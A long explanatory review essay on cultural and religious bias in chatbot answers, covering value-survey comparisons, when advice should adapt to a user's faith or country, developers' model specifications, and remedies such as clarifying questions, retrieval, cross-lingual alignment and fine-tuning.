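The method made some of the narrowing inevitable. It varied only the language of the question, so the model's answers were identical for Egypt, Iraq, Tunisia and the other countries with only Arabic interviews, whatever the real differences between them. The method can't explain why answers in different languages were also close together, but GPT-4o mini is an old, small model, and newer ones may behave differently.

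Asking in Arabic also did not make a much newer model's answers more Saudi. JEV, which TypeSafe released in September 2026, gives a probability for each option in a multiple-choice question and never writes text. In *Calibrated to Whom?*, Asseri and Asseri (2026) had it answer a survey as 12 invented Saudis, as 12 matching Americans, and with no description of the respondent. On a scale from 0 (its answers as Americans) to 1 (its answers as Saudis), the answers with no description scored 0.08 in English and 0.06 in Arabic. These answers differed from both groups' answers in other ways, so JEV was not simply answering as an American.

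### Is the advice too individualist?

Survey answers may be a poor guide to the advice a chatbot gives on a real problem. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested advice on ten dilemmas, such as whether to accept a marriage arranged by family or move abroad when ageing parents need help. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 840 replies for users from ten countries. Two other models scored the replies from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting family and community first) to 5 (strongly individualist).

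The paper reports that the advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than local values in the World Values Survey. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points. For Japan, the advice was 0.43 points less individualist than local values, which the paper attributes to outdated stereotypes of the Japanese as group-minded.

These gaps are unreliable. To compare the survey with the advice, the paper converted each country's average answer to the same 1-to-5 scale, and several averages came out at exactly 1 or 5. According to the paper, these averages reached the end of the survey's own scale, but that would require everyone in the country to give the same extreme answer. The conversion more likely ranked countries against each other. If so, a 5 for Japan means "the highest of these countries", while a 5 for a reply means "strongly individualist", and subtracting one from the other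 makes little sense.

The paper also seems to have used the wrong survey questions. It treats question 45 as being about divorce and question 75 as being about gender roles, but Wedgwood and colleagues classify question 45 under traditional authority and question 75 under trust in institutions. Vicario and colleagues list the divorce question as number 185.

Comparisons between the replies don't depend on the survey and are more useful. The average score was 4.23 for the American baseline, in English with no country named. For the other nine countries, it was 3.94 in the local language with no country named and 3.71 in English with the country named. Using the local language and naming the country each made the advice less individualist, and naming the country had the larger effect.

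When both versions of a question named the country, switching from English to the local language lowered Claude's score by 0.14 and raised Gemini's by 0.14. GPT-5.4's score didn't change significantly. The differences are small and the prompts were machine-translated, but the results suggest that changing the language doesn't shift every model toward the same values.

### What a survey average leaves out

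A poor match with a survey can be a fault of the comparison as well as of the model. One example is the Hofstede survey that Luther and Brown used to measure how far models were from various countries. Each score on it has the form

score = weighted sum of average answers + constant

Researchers choose the constant, and Asseri and Asseri point out that the constants behind the published country scores are unknown. A different constant could move a model's score closer to France's or further from it, even if the model's answers stayed the same. Distances like Luther and Brown's are therefore doubtful. Asseri and Asseri compared JEV's Saudi answers with its American ones, which avoids the problem because the constant cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

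The World Values Survey doesn't have this problem. Amayuelas and colleagues used it to look for a link between a model's values and those of a language's speakers on 11 topics, and found none that was statistically significant. This doesn't show that the two are unrelated. As the researchers acknowledge, with only 16 languages to compare, they could have missed any relationship that wasn't strong.

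An average can also differ from every individual answer. If half a country rates divorce 2 out of 10 and the other half rates it 10, the average is 6. A model that answers 6 would match the country perfectly on Vicario and colleagues' measure, even though no one there gave that answer. Wedgwood and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the full range of answers, but their method favours models whose answers match the majority's.

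A country's average is an even weaker guide to its cultures. Vicario and colleagues used answers in Hindi to represent all of India, where fewer than half the people speak Hindi as their first language. People's views may also have changed since the survey interviews, held between 2017 and 2022, and interviewers asked what people considered justifiable, not what advice they would want.

Even a chatbot that matched local opinion perfectly could give an answer that reflects values the person asking doesn't share. A woman in Delhi who asks in Hindi whether to leave her husband may disagree with most of her neighbours about divorce, and that may be why she is asking a chatbot instead of them.

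## When an answer should adapt to the user's culture or faith

The woman in Delhi who asks whether to leave her husband needs an answer about India. Divorce law there depends partly on religion. Hindus, Muslims and Christians come under different statutes, and couples who had a civil marriage come under another. An answer that ignored all this would be of little use to her, but a chatbot could also make too much of her background. It could respond in at least four ways:

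- Warranted localisation changes an answer because something about the user's situation makes a different answer correct or more useful. Telling her which statute covers her marriage is an example.
- Stereotyping the user means inferring a personal trait from her group, such as that she has no income of her own.
- Presuming a preference means telling her what her group is supposed to want, as in "in your culture, keeping the family together comes first".
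- Withholding means leaving something out because of who she seems to be, such as the number of a women's shelter.

A stereotype can be based on accurate statistics. *When Personalization Becomes Bias*, a 2026 working paper on religion in financial advice, cites research that found a stronger preference for lottery-like stocks in Catholic regions of the United States. A chatbot that recommended such stocks to a user because she was Catholic would still be stereotyping her, since a regional average is very weak evidence of what one investor wants.

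One test of whether a chatbot should adapt an answer to the user's culture or faith is whether the change would still help someone from the same background who disagrees with the majority. Stating Indian divorce law passes, because the law applies even to a woman who thinks it unjust. A remark that Indian families put duty first mostly helps people who already agree. A dissenter may still want to know what the majority thinks, perhaps to predict how her parents will react, but then the chatbot should present it as other people's opinion, not hers.

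How sure a chatbot should be before it adapts depends on the cost of a mistake. Let p be the probability that its guess about the user is right, G the user's gain from the adapted answer if it is right, and L their loss if it is wrong. Adapting is worthwhile on average when

p × G > (1 − p) × L, which is the same as p > L ÷ (G + L)

Suppose, with invented values, that a sentence about halal funds is worth 10 points to an investor who wants them and is a loss of 1 point for anyone else, who has to read it. The chatbot should include the sentence if the chance that the user wants halal funds is above 1/11, or about 9%. If replacing the ordinary funds with halal ones had the same benefit but a loss of 20 points for anyone else, the chatbot would need to be at least 67% sure that the user wants halal funds. It therefore needs much weaker evidence to add an option than to substitute one. However,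 this calculation only covers averages, and the losses may keep falling on the same people, such as Arab Christians whom chatbots assume are Muslim.

### A local law and a religious ruling

A chatbot that knows the user's country should nearly always adapt a legal answer to it. The Delhi case is harder because the woman's use of Hindi doesn't reveal which statute applies. Asking which law she married under would be better than asking her religion, because it is less intrusive and a Hindu couple may have chosen a civil marriage.

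A chatbot can report a harsh law without endorsing it. For example, gay sex is a crime in more than sixty countries, and a gay user in one of them needs to know the penalties. The chatbot can state them without suggesting that the user has done anything wrong.

A user who asks for a religious ruling should get it, even though it binds only those who accept the authority behind it. If someone asks whether Islam permits conventional life insurance, a good answer explains that many jurists object to the interest and uncertainty involved, that some scholars allow it, and that takaful, in which members pool their contributions, is an alternative. Telling the user to think about their own values would not answer the question. An atheist could truthfully state that many jurists object, but telling the user not to buy the policy would be an instruction, and it would be wrong for a Muslim who follows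 one of the more permissive scholars.

Some requests for rulings also involve facts that don't depend on faith. If a user with diabetes asks whether they have to fast during Ramadan, the chatbot should explain that Islam excuses people whose illness makes fasting harmful. It should also say that fasting while on insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar, even if the user asked only about the religious rule.

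### Financial advice and a stated faith

Investment advice is less clear-cut, because religion matters to some investors and not to others who share their faith. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* tested how chatbots handle this by asking ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok for a short email from a financial adviser to a client about the importance of investing in global stocks, buying a house or buying life insurance. Each prompt described the adviser as Christian, Muslim or Hindu, or gave no religion, and did the same for the client, which made 16 pairings. Three researchers, two in the United States and one in Japan, each ran every prompt on all three chatbots, producing 432 emails.

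The researchers then looked for religious wording in the emails. They counted the wording as explicit if an email used terms such as "halal" or "dharma" or quoted scripture, and as implicit if the email only hinted at religion.

| Chatbot | No religious wording | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 15% | 73% | 12% |
| Gemini | 13% | 83% | 4% |
| Grok | 18% | 72% | 10% |

Religious wording appeared in about 82% of the emails about stocks, the lowest share of any topic, and in 87.5% of those about life insurance, the highest.

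The paper calls only the emails in the first column unbiased. When the prompt gave neither the adviser nor the client a religion, the emails never mentioned one. Those emails made up one sixteenth of the total, so they account for about six percentage points of each figure in that column. When the prompt named a religion, the chatbots left it out only about 7 to 13% of the time.

This is probably not bias. Someone who asks for an email from a Hindu adviser to a Hindu client presumably mentions Hinduism for a reason, and a chatbot that ignored it might not be doing what the user asked. Similarly, Veselovsky and colleagues found that naming a country made stories both more faithful to the culture and more stereotyped. The coding was also broad. "Stewardship" counted as explicitly religious, although fund managers use the word about shareholdings, and "values" counted as implicitly religious.

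A more worrying result is that when the adviser had a stated religion and the client did not, the email invoked the adviser's religion in 21 of 27 combinations of religion, decision and chatbot. The paper concludes that the models assume the client shares the adviser's faith. Some emails may well do that, but an adviser who writes "my faith has taught me to plan ahead" isn't assuming the client shares that faith. The coding recorded whose religion an email invoked, which isn't enough to tell these cases apart.

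The study deliberately did not examine whether the recommendations themselves changed, which matters more to many clients than the wording. An email that quotes the Quran while selling a Muslim client an interest-bearing product adapts its style but ignores the part of the client's faith that might affect the decision. The chatbots had little chance to do better because the prompts asked for an email about the importance of buying. The study also tested free versions from mid-2025, so its percentages are out of date.

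If a user mentions being Muslim while asking how to invest, the chatbot should probably mention that funds that avoid interest are available, but it shouldn't assume the user wants them. The paper's review of earlier research found that religiosity was associated with buying takaful (Islamic insurance) among women in South Africa but made no significant difference in some other samples. The rest of the advice, on fees, risk and when the user will need the money, should be the same as for anyone else.

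### A hostile claim about a minority

Suppose a user writes that gay people are a danger to children, and mentions being a Muslim from Egypt. Researchers tested how two early chatbots, ChatGPT 3.5 and Google's Bard, responded to homophobic statements accompanied by varying details of the user's culture and religion. ChatGPT's replies leaned towards cultural relativism, while Bard's stressed human rights and offered more support for gay people. Both chatbots' replies changed significantly depending on the user's stated background.

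Both systems are long gone, and more recent evidence is indirect. Piper's test and the informal one from March 2026 both covered homosexuality in several languages, but neither combined a hostile claim with a stated religion. A repeat on current models should record separately whether the background changes the facts in a reply, the support it offers or only its tone, because some of these changes are more objectionable than others.

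The claim about children is a factual claim, and it is false in every country, so the user's background gives no reason to soften the correction. That background may be a good reason to word the correction differently or to begin with something the user cares about, such as protecting children.

If the user had written that gay relationships are sinful, that would be a religious claim, and the chatbot could accurately say that most Muslim scholars teach this and a minority disagree. But the chatbot should not treat a claim that gay people deserve to be beaten as a local custom, because the people it would harm have not agreed to it.

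Local conditions can also change the right advice while the values behind it stay the same. A gay teenager in a tolerant city might do well to tell their parents. In a country where that could lead to violence or arrest, the same concern for the teenager's safety would justify advising much more caution. The chatbot should still give them the same accurate information about sexuality, and it should not assume that a user who mentions Islam and homosexuality together is hostile, since that user may be gay.

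### The argument for adapting

The general case for adapting has three premises:

1. An answer should serve the person who asked for it.
2. A person's culture or faith affects what serves them.
3. A cue tells the chatbot what that culture or faith is.

The first premise considers only the user, but a reply about a minority also affects members of that minority. A reply can also please users without serving them. A user who fears for children's safety is better served by the truth about where the dangers lie. Someone who favours adapting can accept both points and still put the user's needs first when nobody else could be harmed, as with questions about wedding prices or the end of a fast.

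The second premise is true of some questions but not others. Faith affects what a person can eat, for example, but not how to balance a chemical equation. It also affects some people more than others, as the research on takaful suggests. The premise is safest when the answer depends on something the user can't opt out of, such as a law or the local emergency number, and weakest when it depends on what people in a group tend to like.

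The third premise is the weakest. A request for halal recipes might come from someone expecting a Muslim guest. Even "I'm Catholic" may come from a user who hasn't been to Mass for twenty years. Asking the user is the usual suggestion, but Su and Cardie found that models rarely do so. A chatbot can also adapt without knowing the user's culture or faith, by saying "if you avoid interest, these funds may suit you". This keeps most of the benefit of adapting and lets users decide whether the condition applies to them.

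### The argument for one answer for everyone

The same words can express different questions depending on who is asking. A chatbot that gives users in Madrid and Mexico City the same emergency number treats them alike only superficially, because the two cities use different numbers. This weakens the fairness argument for giving everyone the same answer, which is that it seems unfair to answer the same question differently because of who is asking. In practice, the single answer may be the American one, so a policy of never adapting could leave that default in place for everyone.

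Opponents of adapting answers can also argue that chatbots are bad at guessing who people are, and that the mistakes mostly affect minorities within a group. This is a strong reason not to guess from a name or a language, but a weak reason to ignore a user who has stated their country and religion and asked for an answer that fits them.

A good reason to give all users the same facts is that people who disagree need common facts to argue about. If a chatbot gives lower death tolls in Hebrew than in Arabic, as Steinert and Kazenwadel found with GPT-3.5, two people who ask it about the same airstrike may disagree more than they did before. The objection that some facts are local doesn't apply here, because the number of people who died in a strike doesn't depend on who asks. The chatbot could still give each reader different background on the strike, as long as it gives both the same death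 toll.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because the argument for adapting is convincing about users' circumstances and the argument for uniformity about facts that hold everywhere. Neither settles what a chatbot should do when the disagreement is about values.

### Relativism, universal standards and user choice

A relativist holds that moral standards get their authority from the communities that live by them. On this view, a Californian company has no more right to correct Nigerians about family duty than a Nigerian company has to correct Californians. The point is more pressing for chatbots because one model answers questions from hundreds of millions of people, far more than a missionary could reach. Vicario and colleagues' results also give relativists reason to suspect that what a model presents as neutral on divorce or abortion is just the range of opinion in rich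 Western democracies.

Communities disagree internally, so somebody has to decide which view represents them. A chatbot that adapts to "Indian values" in Delhi will probably give the view of the majority, or of whoever has published the most, and a woman considering divorce may get her in-laws' view. Relativism also supports tolerance less than it appears to, because if all moral standards are local, so is the rule that outsiders should not impose theirs.

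Universalists reply that some protections belong to people as individuals, whatever their community thinks, and that those who need them most are often at odds with their community. Human rights have a better claim to be the common standard than any one company's opinions. When the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, 48 states voted for it, eight abstained and none voted against. The researchers who tested ChatGPT 3.5 and Bard took this side, arguing that any effort to make AI more culturally diverse needs to be grounded in fundamental human rights.

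Human rights settle only some questions about values. Saudi Arabia was one of eight states that abstained from the vote on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, partly because it objected to a right to change religion, and states that accept the same rights still disagree about how to apply them. Rights also don't answer most questions about values, such as whether a woman should turn down a job abroad because her parents are ageing. Universalism is most convincing as a minimum standard, which would rule out contempt for a minority but let most advice adapt to the user's culture or faith.

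A third position lets users choose the standard, rather than the developer or the local majority. A user could ask for a Catholic answer or a secular one. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a broader political reason for this kind of approach, which is that control over AI shouldn't be concentrated in a few hands.

User choice works well for people who know what to ask for, but many never change a setting, so the chatbot still needs a default way to answer them. OpenAI has acknowledged both points, writing that no single set of behaviours is likely to suit everyone but that "the defaults of a model are powerful". People whose views match the default get a suitable answer without asking, while others have to request one each time, an imbalance Seth and colleagues objected to in the case of Muslim stories. A user's choice also can't justify a reply that harms somebody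 else.

### What the developers' rules require

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how each company wants its models to behave. Neither contains much about religion, as Wingate and colleagues noted, so guidance on when to adapt an answer to the user's culture or faith mostly has to come from more general instructions.

Anthropic's constitution relies more on judgment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. The January 2026 version says Claude should be a presence that people of many religions and worldviews would have reason to welcome, and should be wary of flattening the world's diversity. It also says that explaining what a religious teaching means to believers doesn't imply endorsing it, which covers requests for religious rulings. These principles are harder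 to apply to cases such as the extra warmth that Anthropic measured in Claude's Hindi replies, which could be good manners or a stereotype.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is more definite because it ranks its rules. Contextual cues or a user's history can override the weakest rules, called guidelines, even if the user gives no instruction. Only an explicit instruction can change the defaults one level up. In ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products, personalisation and localisation must never override anything above the guideline level, except to comply with the law. OpenAI has since replaced this edition, but Mowshowitz found that the October 2026 revision left the group of principles containing this limit unchanged.

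The legal exception could allow a model to withhold information that a government has banned. The 2025 edition partly addresses this by promising more transparency when local laws significantly change a model's behaviour, especially where human rights are at stake. It also commits OpenAI to giving people easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information, but does not explain what happens if a local law forbids that information.

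Objectivity is one of the stronger defaults in OpenAI's Model Spec. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear. A Catholic who asks about abortion should therefore get the same range of views as anyone else, unless they ask for the Church's view. This is closest to the user-choice position, and it would rule out adapting answers to most presumed preferences.

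The October 2026 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec also has a new section on context, which is relevant when a model infers a user's culture or faith. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that a model should not use information about a user "merely because it is available". It should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, and when a matter is unclear or sensitive, it should state its assumption or ask. It also should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference, so a single search for halal recipes would not be a reason to treat someone as Muslim in every later conversation.

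Another addition to the Model Spec could have the opposite effect. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), models should follow the social and professional norms of the setting under the new edition. In some settings, the norm is to speak of a minority with contempt. Under the same part of the Spec, models should also consider everyone their work affects, including people who merely appear in it, which is a reason not to follow such a norm.

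OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, and the Spec's examples may not help much with difficult cases. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers. KIberblick describes one that hardly anyone would dispute, in which a user has told the model that she is pregnant and the model must not reveal this in a draft to her colleagues.

日本時事新聞 describes a user who once asked the model to stop them ordering sweets on impulse and now wants a lava cake. The model should check whether the user means to make an exception, since the Spec treats both placing the order without comment and flatly refusing as mistakes. Similarly, if a user asked for help keeping kosher and then orders a cheeseburger, the model may question the order because the user asked for that help. If the model had only inferred from a surname that the user was Jewish, it should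 place the order without asking.

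## What reduces the bias, and by how much

A chatbot can follow rules about context only if it detects when information about the user is missing, uses the information it has and has the relevant facts. When information is missing, it can ask the user or give answers for several places. Training can make it better at using the information it gets. If it learned little about a culture or faith, developers can let it look up facts, train it on more data or build a separate model.

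### Asking the user, or answering for several places

A user can supply a missing country in one word. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) tests whether simply adding a sample conversation to a model's instructions gets it to ask for such details. In the sample, a user asks where the City-County Building is, the assistant asks which city they mean, and the user says Salt Lake City. The instructions also discourage the model from asking repeatedly or listing every possible meaning first.

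*ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) found that ten models tended to answer too soon and got worse as conversations grew longer. It also introduced an agent that breaks the decision to ask or answer into steps, such as tracking what the user has said and planning the next move. The agent was significantly better at making that decision.

Both tests are general, and no published study seems to have measured how much clarifying questions improve answers about cultures or religions. Veselovsky and colleagues tested the effect of naming the country in the question, which gives a rough idea of the possible gain, because a user who replies "Turkey" to a clarifying question supplies the same cue as one who wrote it at the start. On questions about customs and laws, naming the country raised Gemma 2 9B's share of local answers by 23 percentage points.

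Su and Cardie found that models hardly ever ask what the user meant, and they think training is to blame because it rewards answers that raters find helpful. Giving models relevant Wikipedia passages raised their accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46% to 55% on average, but made them even less likely to ask. Seeing a passage that contains an answer seems to lead models to assume that the question has only one answer.

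Listing answers by country spares the user a follow-up question, which matters to someone who needs an ambulance. But the list helps only if it includes the user's country. A list of five Spanish-speaking countries leaves out most of the 20 in LocQA, and the models in that test favoured the large ones. Asking which country the user means is better when a long answer depends on it. As Wang and Suresh point out, a model has to work out which country's rules apply before it can reason about taxes or complaints procedures, so a wrong guess can make the rest of the answer wrong.

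### Training models to use the cues they get

*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* tested models on six versions of each conversation, with cues about the user's culture ranging from none to "I am from France". Some versions contained only a hint, such as the user mentioning a thermometer bought from the French retailer Fnac. A good answer to that user would give a temperature as 40 °C rather than the 104 °F an American would want. Models often picked up the hint but did not use it in their answers.

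*CultureConverse* (2026) provides training data for this skill. It simulates users from 10 regions of East and Southeast Asia who want practical help and reveal only part of their background. Fine-tuning models on 27,860 of these dialogues improved their help in similar conversations, as well as their results on multiple-choice tests of cultural knowledge and on a safety task. The gains on the multiple-choice tests and the safety task are the more useful finding, because a model trained and tested in the same simulator may just learn patterns specific to that simulator. Real users may still give vaguer hints than simulated ones.

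### Sharing knowledge across languages without losing local answers

Some training has the opposite effect and weakens language as a cue. Developers want a fact learned in English to be available in Korean too, so they train the model to represent a sentence and its translation in similar ways. This technique, called cross-lingual alignment, helps when the answer is the same everywhere, such as what percentage of the body is water, but it can do harm when the answer depends on the country, such as the emergency number.

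Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, measured both effects on Gemma 3 12B in six languages: Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic. They compared each aligned version with the original model:

transfer = change in accuracy on questions with the same answer everywhere

localisation = change in accuracy on questions whose answer depends on the culture

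The cultural questions came from BLEnD, a test about everyday life in different countries. The researchers removed phrases such as "in Greece", so the language was the only cue.

All four alignment methods reduced localisation and, on average, improved transfer. The largest gain in transfer, 2.3 percentage points, came from rewarding the model for giving a sentence and its translation similar activations in the middle layers. Training the model to prefer replies in the language of the question gained 1.9 points on general questions but lost 3.4 on cultural ones. Ordinary instruction tuning on translated examples gained 0.9 points and harmed cultural answers the least.

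The training data may partly explain why cultural answers got worse. The researchers machine-translated about 6,000 English requests and replies, and training on an American reply translated into Korean teaches the model to give American answers in Korean. But the data can't be the whole explanation, because the fourth method also made cultural answers worse, and it involves no further training, only a steering vector that pushes the model towards English.

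Han and colleagues then tried to restore the local answers. In the model's deeper layers, the directions that push it towards English and towards local answers are nearly perpendicular, so moving along one hardly affects the other. They added the English vector at layer 20 of 48 and a localising vector at layer 28. This combination improved both kinds of answer. The models also chose American or British options less often, but by no more than about 4 points.

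The most strongly aligned models recovered least, and Han and colleagues conclude that some cultural nuances are "irretrievably lost". That conclusion is too strong, because one failed repair doesn't rule out others. The questions also didn't name a country, so an aligned model may still contain the Greek fact but more often answer as if the user isn't in Greece. Putting "in Greece" back into the questions would help show whether the fact is lost.

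### Looking things up

With retrieval, software searches a collection of documents or the web and adds relevant passages to the prompt before the model answers. Retrieval is the most obvious remedy for thin coverage because it doesn't require retraining the model.

Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash access to Google Search. The model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about Ethiopia rose from 60.3% to 74.2%. For example, it had named Real Madrid as Ethiopia's most popular sports team, but with search it correctly chose "coffee", short for the Ethiopian Coffee club. The paper singles out Ethiopia as its example, so gains for the other nine countries in the study may be smaller.

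A purpose-built collection of cultural facts raised the Ethiopian score only to 62.9%. The collection lacked many of the facts needed to answer the questions, and two of its four sources were skewed toward the United States, which accounted for 19% and 25% of their entries.

The researchers also asked questions such as which of four nationalities "a fighter" probably has, where the right response is to say that you can't tell. On these questions, search made Gemini choose the stereotyped nationality considerably more often, perhaps because web pages repeat the stereotypes.

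Nine evaluators from each of ten countries rated how culturally informed stories about their country were, and the average ratings with and without search didn't differ significantly. Search added specific dishes and games to a story set in Mexico. But Gemini sometimes summarised its search results instead of telling a story, which lowered its ratings, so the lack of a significant difference partly reflects a fault that developers could fix.

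Newer models have gained less from search, though on harder tests. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 1,064 short-answer questions in 11 languages, which native speakers wrote from local sources. Web search raised the scores of GPT-5.2 and Doubao 2.0 Lite by 4 to 5 percentage points but did not raise DeepSeek V3.2's. *MINERVA-Cultural* (2026) found that search raised GPT-5's score on questions about videos from different cultures from 42.2 to 44.8. The main difficulty in that test was recognising what was on screen, which a text search can do little to help with.

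Chen and colleagues found English pages that directly answered only 43 of their 913 non-English questions. Yet in one comparison, translating the questions into English raised the score from 21.1 to 25.5, almost as much as searching in the original language, which raised it to 25.9. Doing both gave 25.8. Because so few English pages had the answers, the gain from translation probably came from the model reading or recalling information better in English.

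Local pages may exist but rank below better-known international ones. *CORAL* (2026) argues that rewriting or translating the query can't fix this if the software keeps searching the same collection. On this view, the software should check whether the passages it finds suit the user's culture before the model answers, and search elsewhere if they don't.

### Fine-tuning on survey answers

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. In September 2026, Czolgowski and Iyasele tested whether a small amount of fine-tuning could bring a model's answers closer to those of the people it matched worst (*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*).

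They used one question from the World Values Survey, "How important is God in your life?", with answers from 1 to 10. They divided respondents from China, Slovakia and the United States into 63 groups by country, sex, age and education. Each model then answered 100 times as a member of each group. The measure of mismatch was

distance = (1/9) × Σ |F_people(k) − F_model(k)|, summed over k = 1 to 9

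F(k) is the share of answers at k or below. A distance of 0 means the model's answers are distributed the same way as the group's, and 1 means the two are at opposite ends of the scale. The measure counts how far answers would have to move, so answering 5 instead of 6 adds less to the distance than answering 5 instead of 10. For example, 37% of American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education answered 10. Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters, answered 5 about 90% of the time when playing one of them, which gave a distance of 0.365.

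The five groups Bielik did worst on were all American. The researchers trained Bielik on 1,180 examples of how those groups answered other survey questions, excluding any about religion. They used LoRA, which leaves the model's existing numbers unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. Training took less than 15 minutes. The table shows the average distances before and after training, calculated from the paper's figures.

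| Groups Bielik played | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The five American groups in the training data | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| The other 12 American groups | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 23 Slovak groups | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 23 Chinese groups | 0.17 | 0.25 |

All five target groups improved, by an average of 16.8%. But 20 of the 23 Chinese groups got worse, and Bielik's five worst groups now all consisted of older Chinese people. The average distance across all 63 groups rose slightly, from about 0.23 to 0.24.

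Czolgowski and Iyasele take the improvement as a sign that Bielik had learned how these Americans think, since it had never trained on questions about religion. A simpler explanation is that training made it give higher numbers for everyone. That would bring its answers closer to those of Americans and Slovaks, many of whom are religious, and further from those of the Chinese, 52% of whom answered 1. They also conclude that the training shifted answers globally, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it taught the model about a particular culture.

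The results for Qwen3 4B, a smaller Chinese model, also suggest that it learned little about culture. It did worst on Chinese groups, so the researchers trained it on 1,003 Chinese answers. It then did worse on four of the five groups, and the average distance rose by 13.9%. For the group the paper illustrates, Qwen had already overstated the importance of God, and it did so even more after training.

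The study shows why developers need to check groups they weren't trying to help. The average change across the other 58 groups was small and not statistically significant, but the Chinese groups among them had large losses. The study used only one survey question and two fairly small models, so it can't show that fine-tuning generally moves bias from one group to another instead of removing it. The method may also have been a poor choice, because it trained the models on each group's most common answer and then tested whether they could reproduce the full spread of answers.

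### Do more capable models solve the problem?

Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested whether models that are better at a language also better reflect its speakers' values. They asked models in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese to imagine surveying random people on a topic and write down the replies. They then compared the share of favourable replies with real survey results.

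Google's Gemma models matched people's values better as their language skills improved, in all four languages. OpenAI's models clearly showed this pattern only in English, and their match got worse in Dutch. The consistency of a model's answers predicted the match better than its language skills did.

Each family had only three models, all from 2024 or earlier, so this is a small basis for a general conclusion. Even the best match had a correlation of only about 0.4. Bias toward American values also depended on the language. In Dutch, five of the six models were closer to American values than to local ones, while in Portuguese none were.

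Newer models do better on factual questions. In Chen and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2 scored 45.4, GPT-5.4 scored 50.9 and GPT-5.5 scored 55.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 68.7, but its lead may be partly due to the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro also graded the answers, and the researchers used GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and Doubao to filter out questions that were too easy, which may have put newer versions of those models at a disadvantage. The filtering makes the questions harder than most that users ask, so these scores probably understate how well the models answer questions about everyday customs.

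Claude Opus 4.7 is an apparent exception. It scored lower than Opus 4.6 and did very badly in Chinese (11.3) and Thai (16.9). Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that a capable model can have patchy cultural knowledge. But the scoring penalises a model for giving no definite answer, which Opus 4.7 did 39% of the time, even though a user may well prefer "I'm not sure" to a confident mistake. Opus 4.7 gave a wrong answer only 22% of the time, less often than any of the other 20 models.

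Greater capability therefore seems to help most with coverage. It helps less with the default country, since Mor-Lan and colleagues found that larger models gave more American answers when a question didn't specify a country.

Knowing more about a culture doesn't guarantee respectful answers either. *AdaCultureSafe* (2026) tested models on both their knowledge of customs and their respect for them, and concluded that respect didn't depend on knowledge.

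### Models built for a region or a faith

Supporters of specialised models say that they give more relevant answers and let people decide how software represents them. *Aligning AI with Culture*, in Communications of the ACM, describes several projects. Local communities manage the Masakhane Research Foundation's research on African languages. BharatGen, which India's government launched in 2024, built a model from scratch with 25% of its training data in Indian languages, compared with about 0.01% in large mainstream models.

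The article includes no test results, but other studies provide some evidence. Zhang and colleagues found that models adapted to Greek, Polish, Persian or Arabic did better on cultural questions in those languages than in English. Chen and colleagues tested two models with 1.7 billion parameters on 84 questions in French. CroissantLLM, which has a French focus, got 11 right, while the general-purpose Qwen3 got three. Chen and colleagues call this trend evidence because the models also differed in other ways.

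A model's size can matter more than its local focus, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a large general model, scored about 80 on the French questions, while CroissantLLM, a small local one, scored about 13. For facts, a French user is better off with the large model. A small local model makes more sense where large models have very little information about a culture, or where a community wants to keep control of its data.

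A local developer also doesn't guarantee local values. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen3 4B matched Chinese respondents less closely than it matched Americans or Slovaks. Adding more local text can also introduce a government's views, as Waight and colleagues' experiment with scripted news showed. People can disagree about who should govern a local model and what should go into it, according to Communications of the ACM.

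For a faith-specific model, these arguments are about who speaks for the faith. The Catholic Church has a central teaching authority and a published catechism, so a developer can easily find its official position, although many Catholics disagree with parts of it. Judaism, Hinduism and Sunni Islam have no single authority that all their followers accept, and even a Shia chatbot has to ask which jurist the user follows or report several rulings.

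Whoever chooses a religious chatbot's sources, whether a company founder, a seminary or a government, therefore chooses its default. Users may find this default harder to notice than a general chatbot's, because a product presented as Muslim or Hindu seems to represent the whole religion. Developers could publish their list of sources and name the authority behind each ruling, as hyder.ai is meant to do. OpinionGPT, a research model that Czolgowski and Iyasele describe, goes further by letting users choose among eleven versions trained on different groups' views. A religious chatbot could similarly let users choose among its religion's schools of thought.

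### Does fluency hide a Western frame?

Barkin (2026), in *AI fluency hides a persistent Western bias*, doubts that local additions go deep enough. Barkin, an anthropologist who has studied Indonesia for more than 30 years, describes a friend there who asked ChatGPT about a family dispute. It replied in perfect Indonesian but advised the friend to put their own preferences first and consider cutting off relatives who didn't respect their boundaries. Barkin also criticizes regional models such as SEA-LION, for Southeast Asia, because they add local languages and information to an American model.

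Barkin then tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on Indonesian concepts. One was *malu*, which dictionaries translate as "shame" but which anthropologists describe as an awareness of one's place among other people. The models' definitions of the word included this social side, but when a question only used it in a scenario, their answers treated *malu* as a private feeling to manage through self-reflection and confidence-building.

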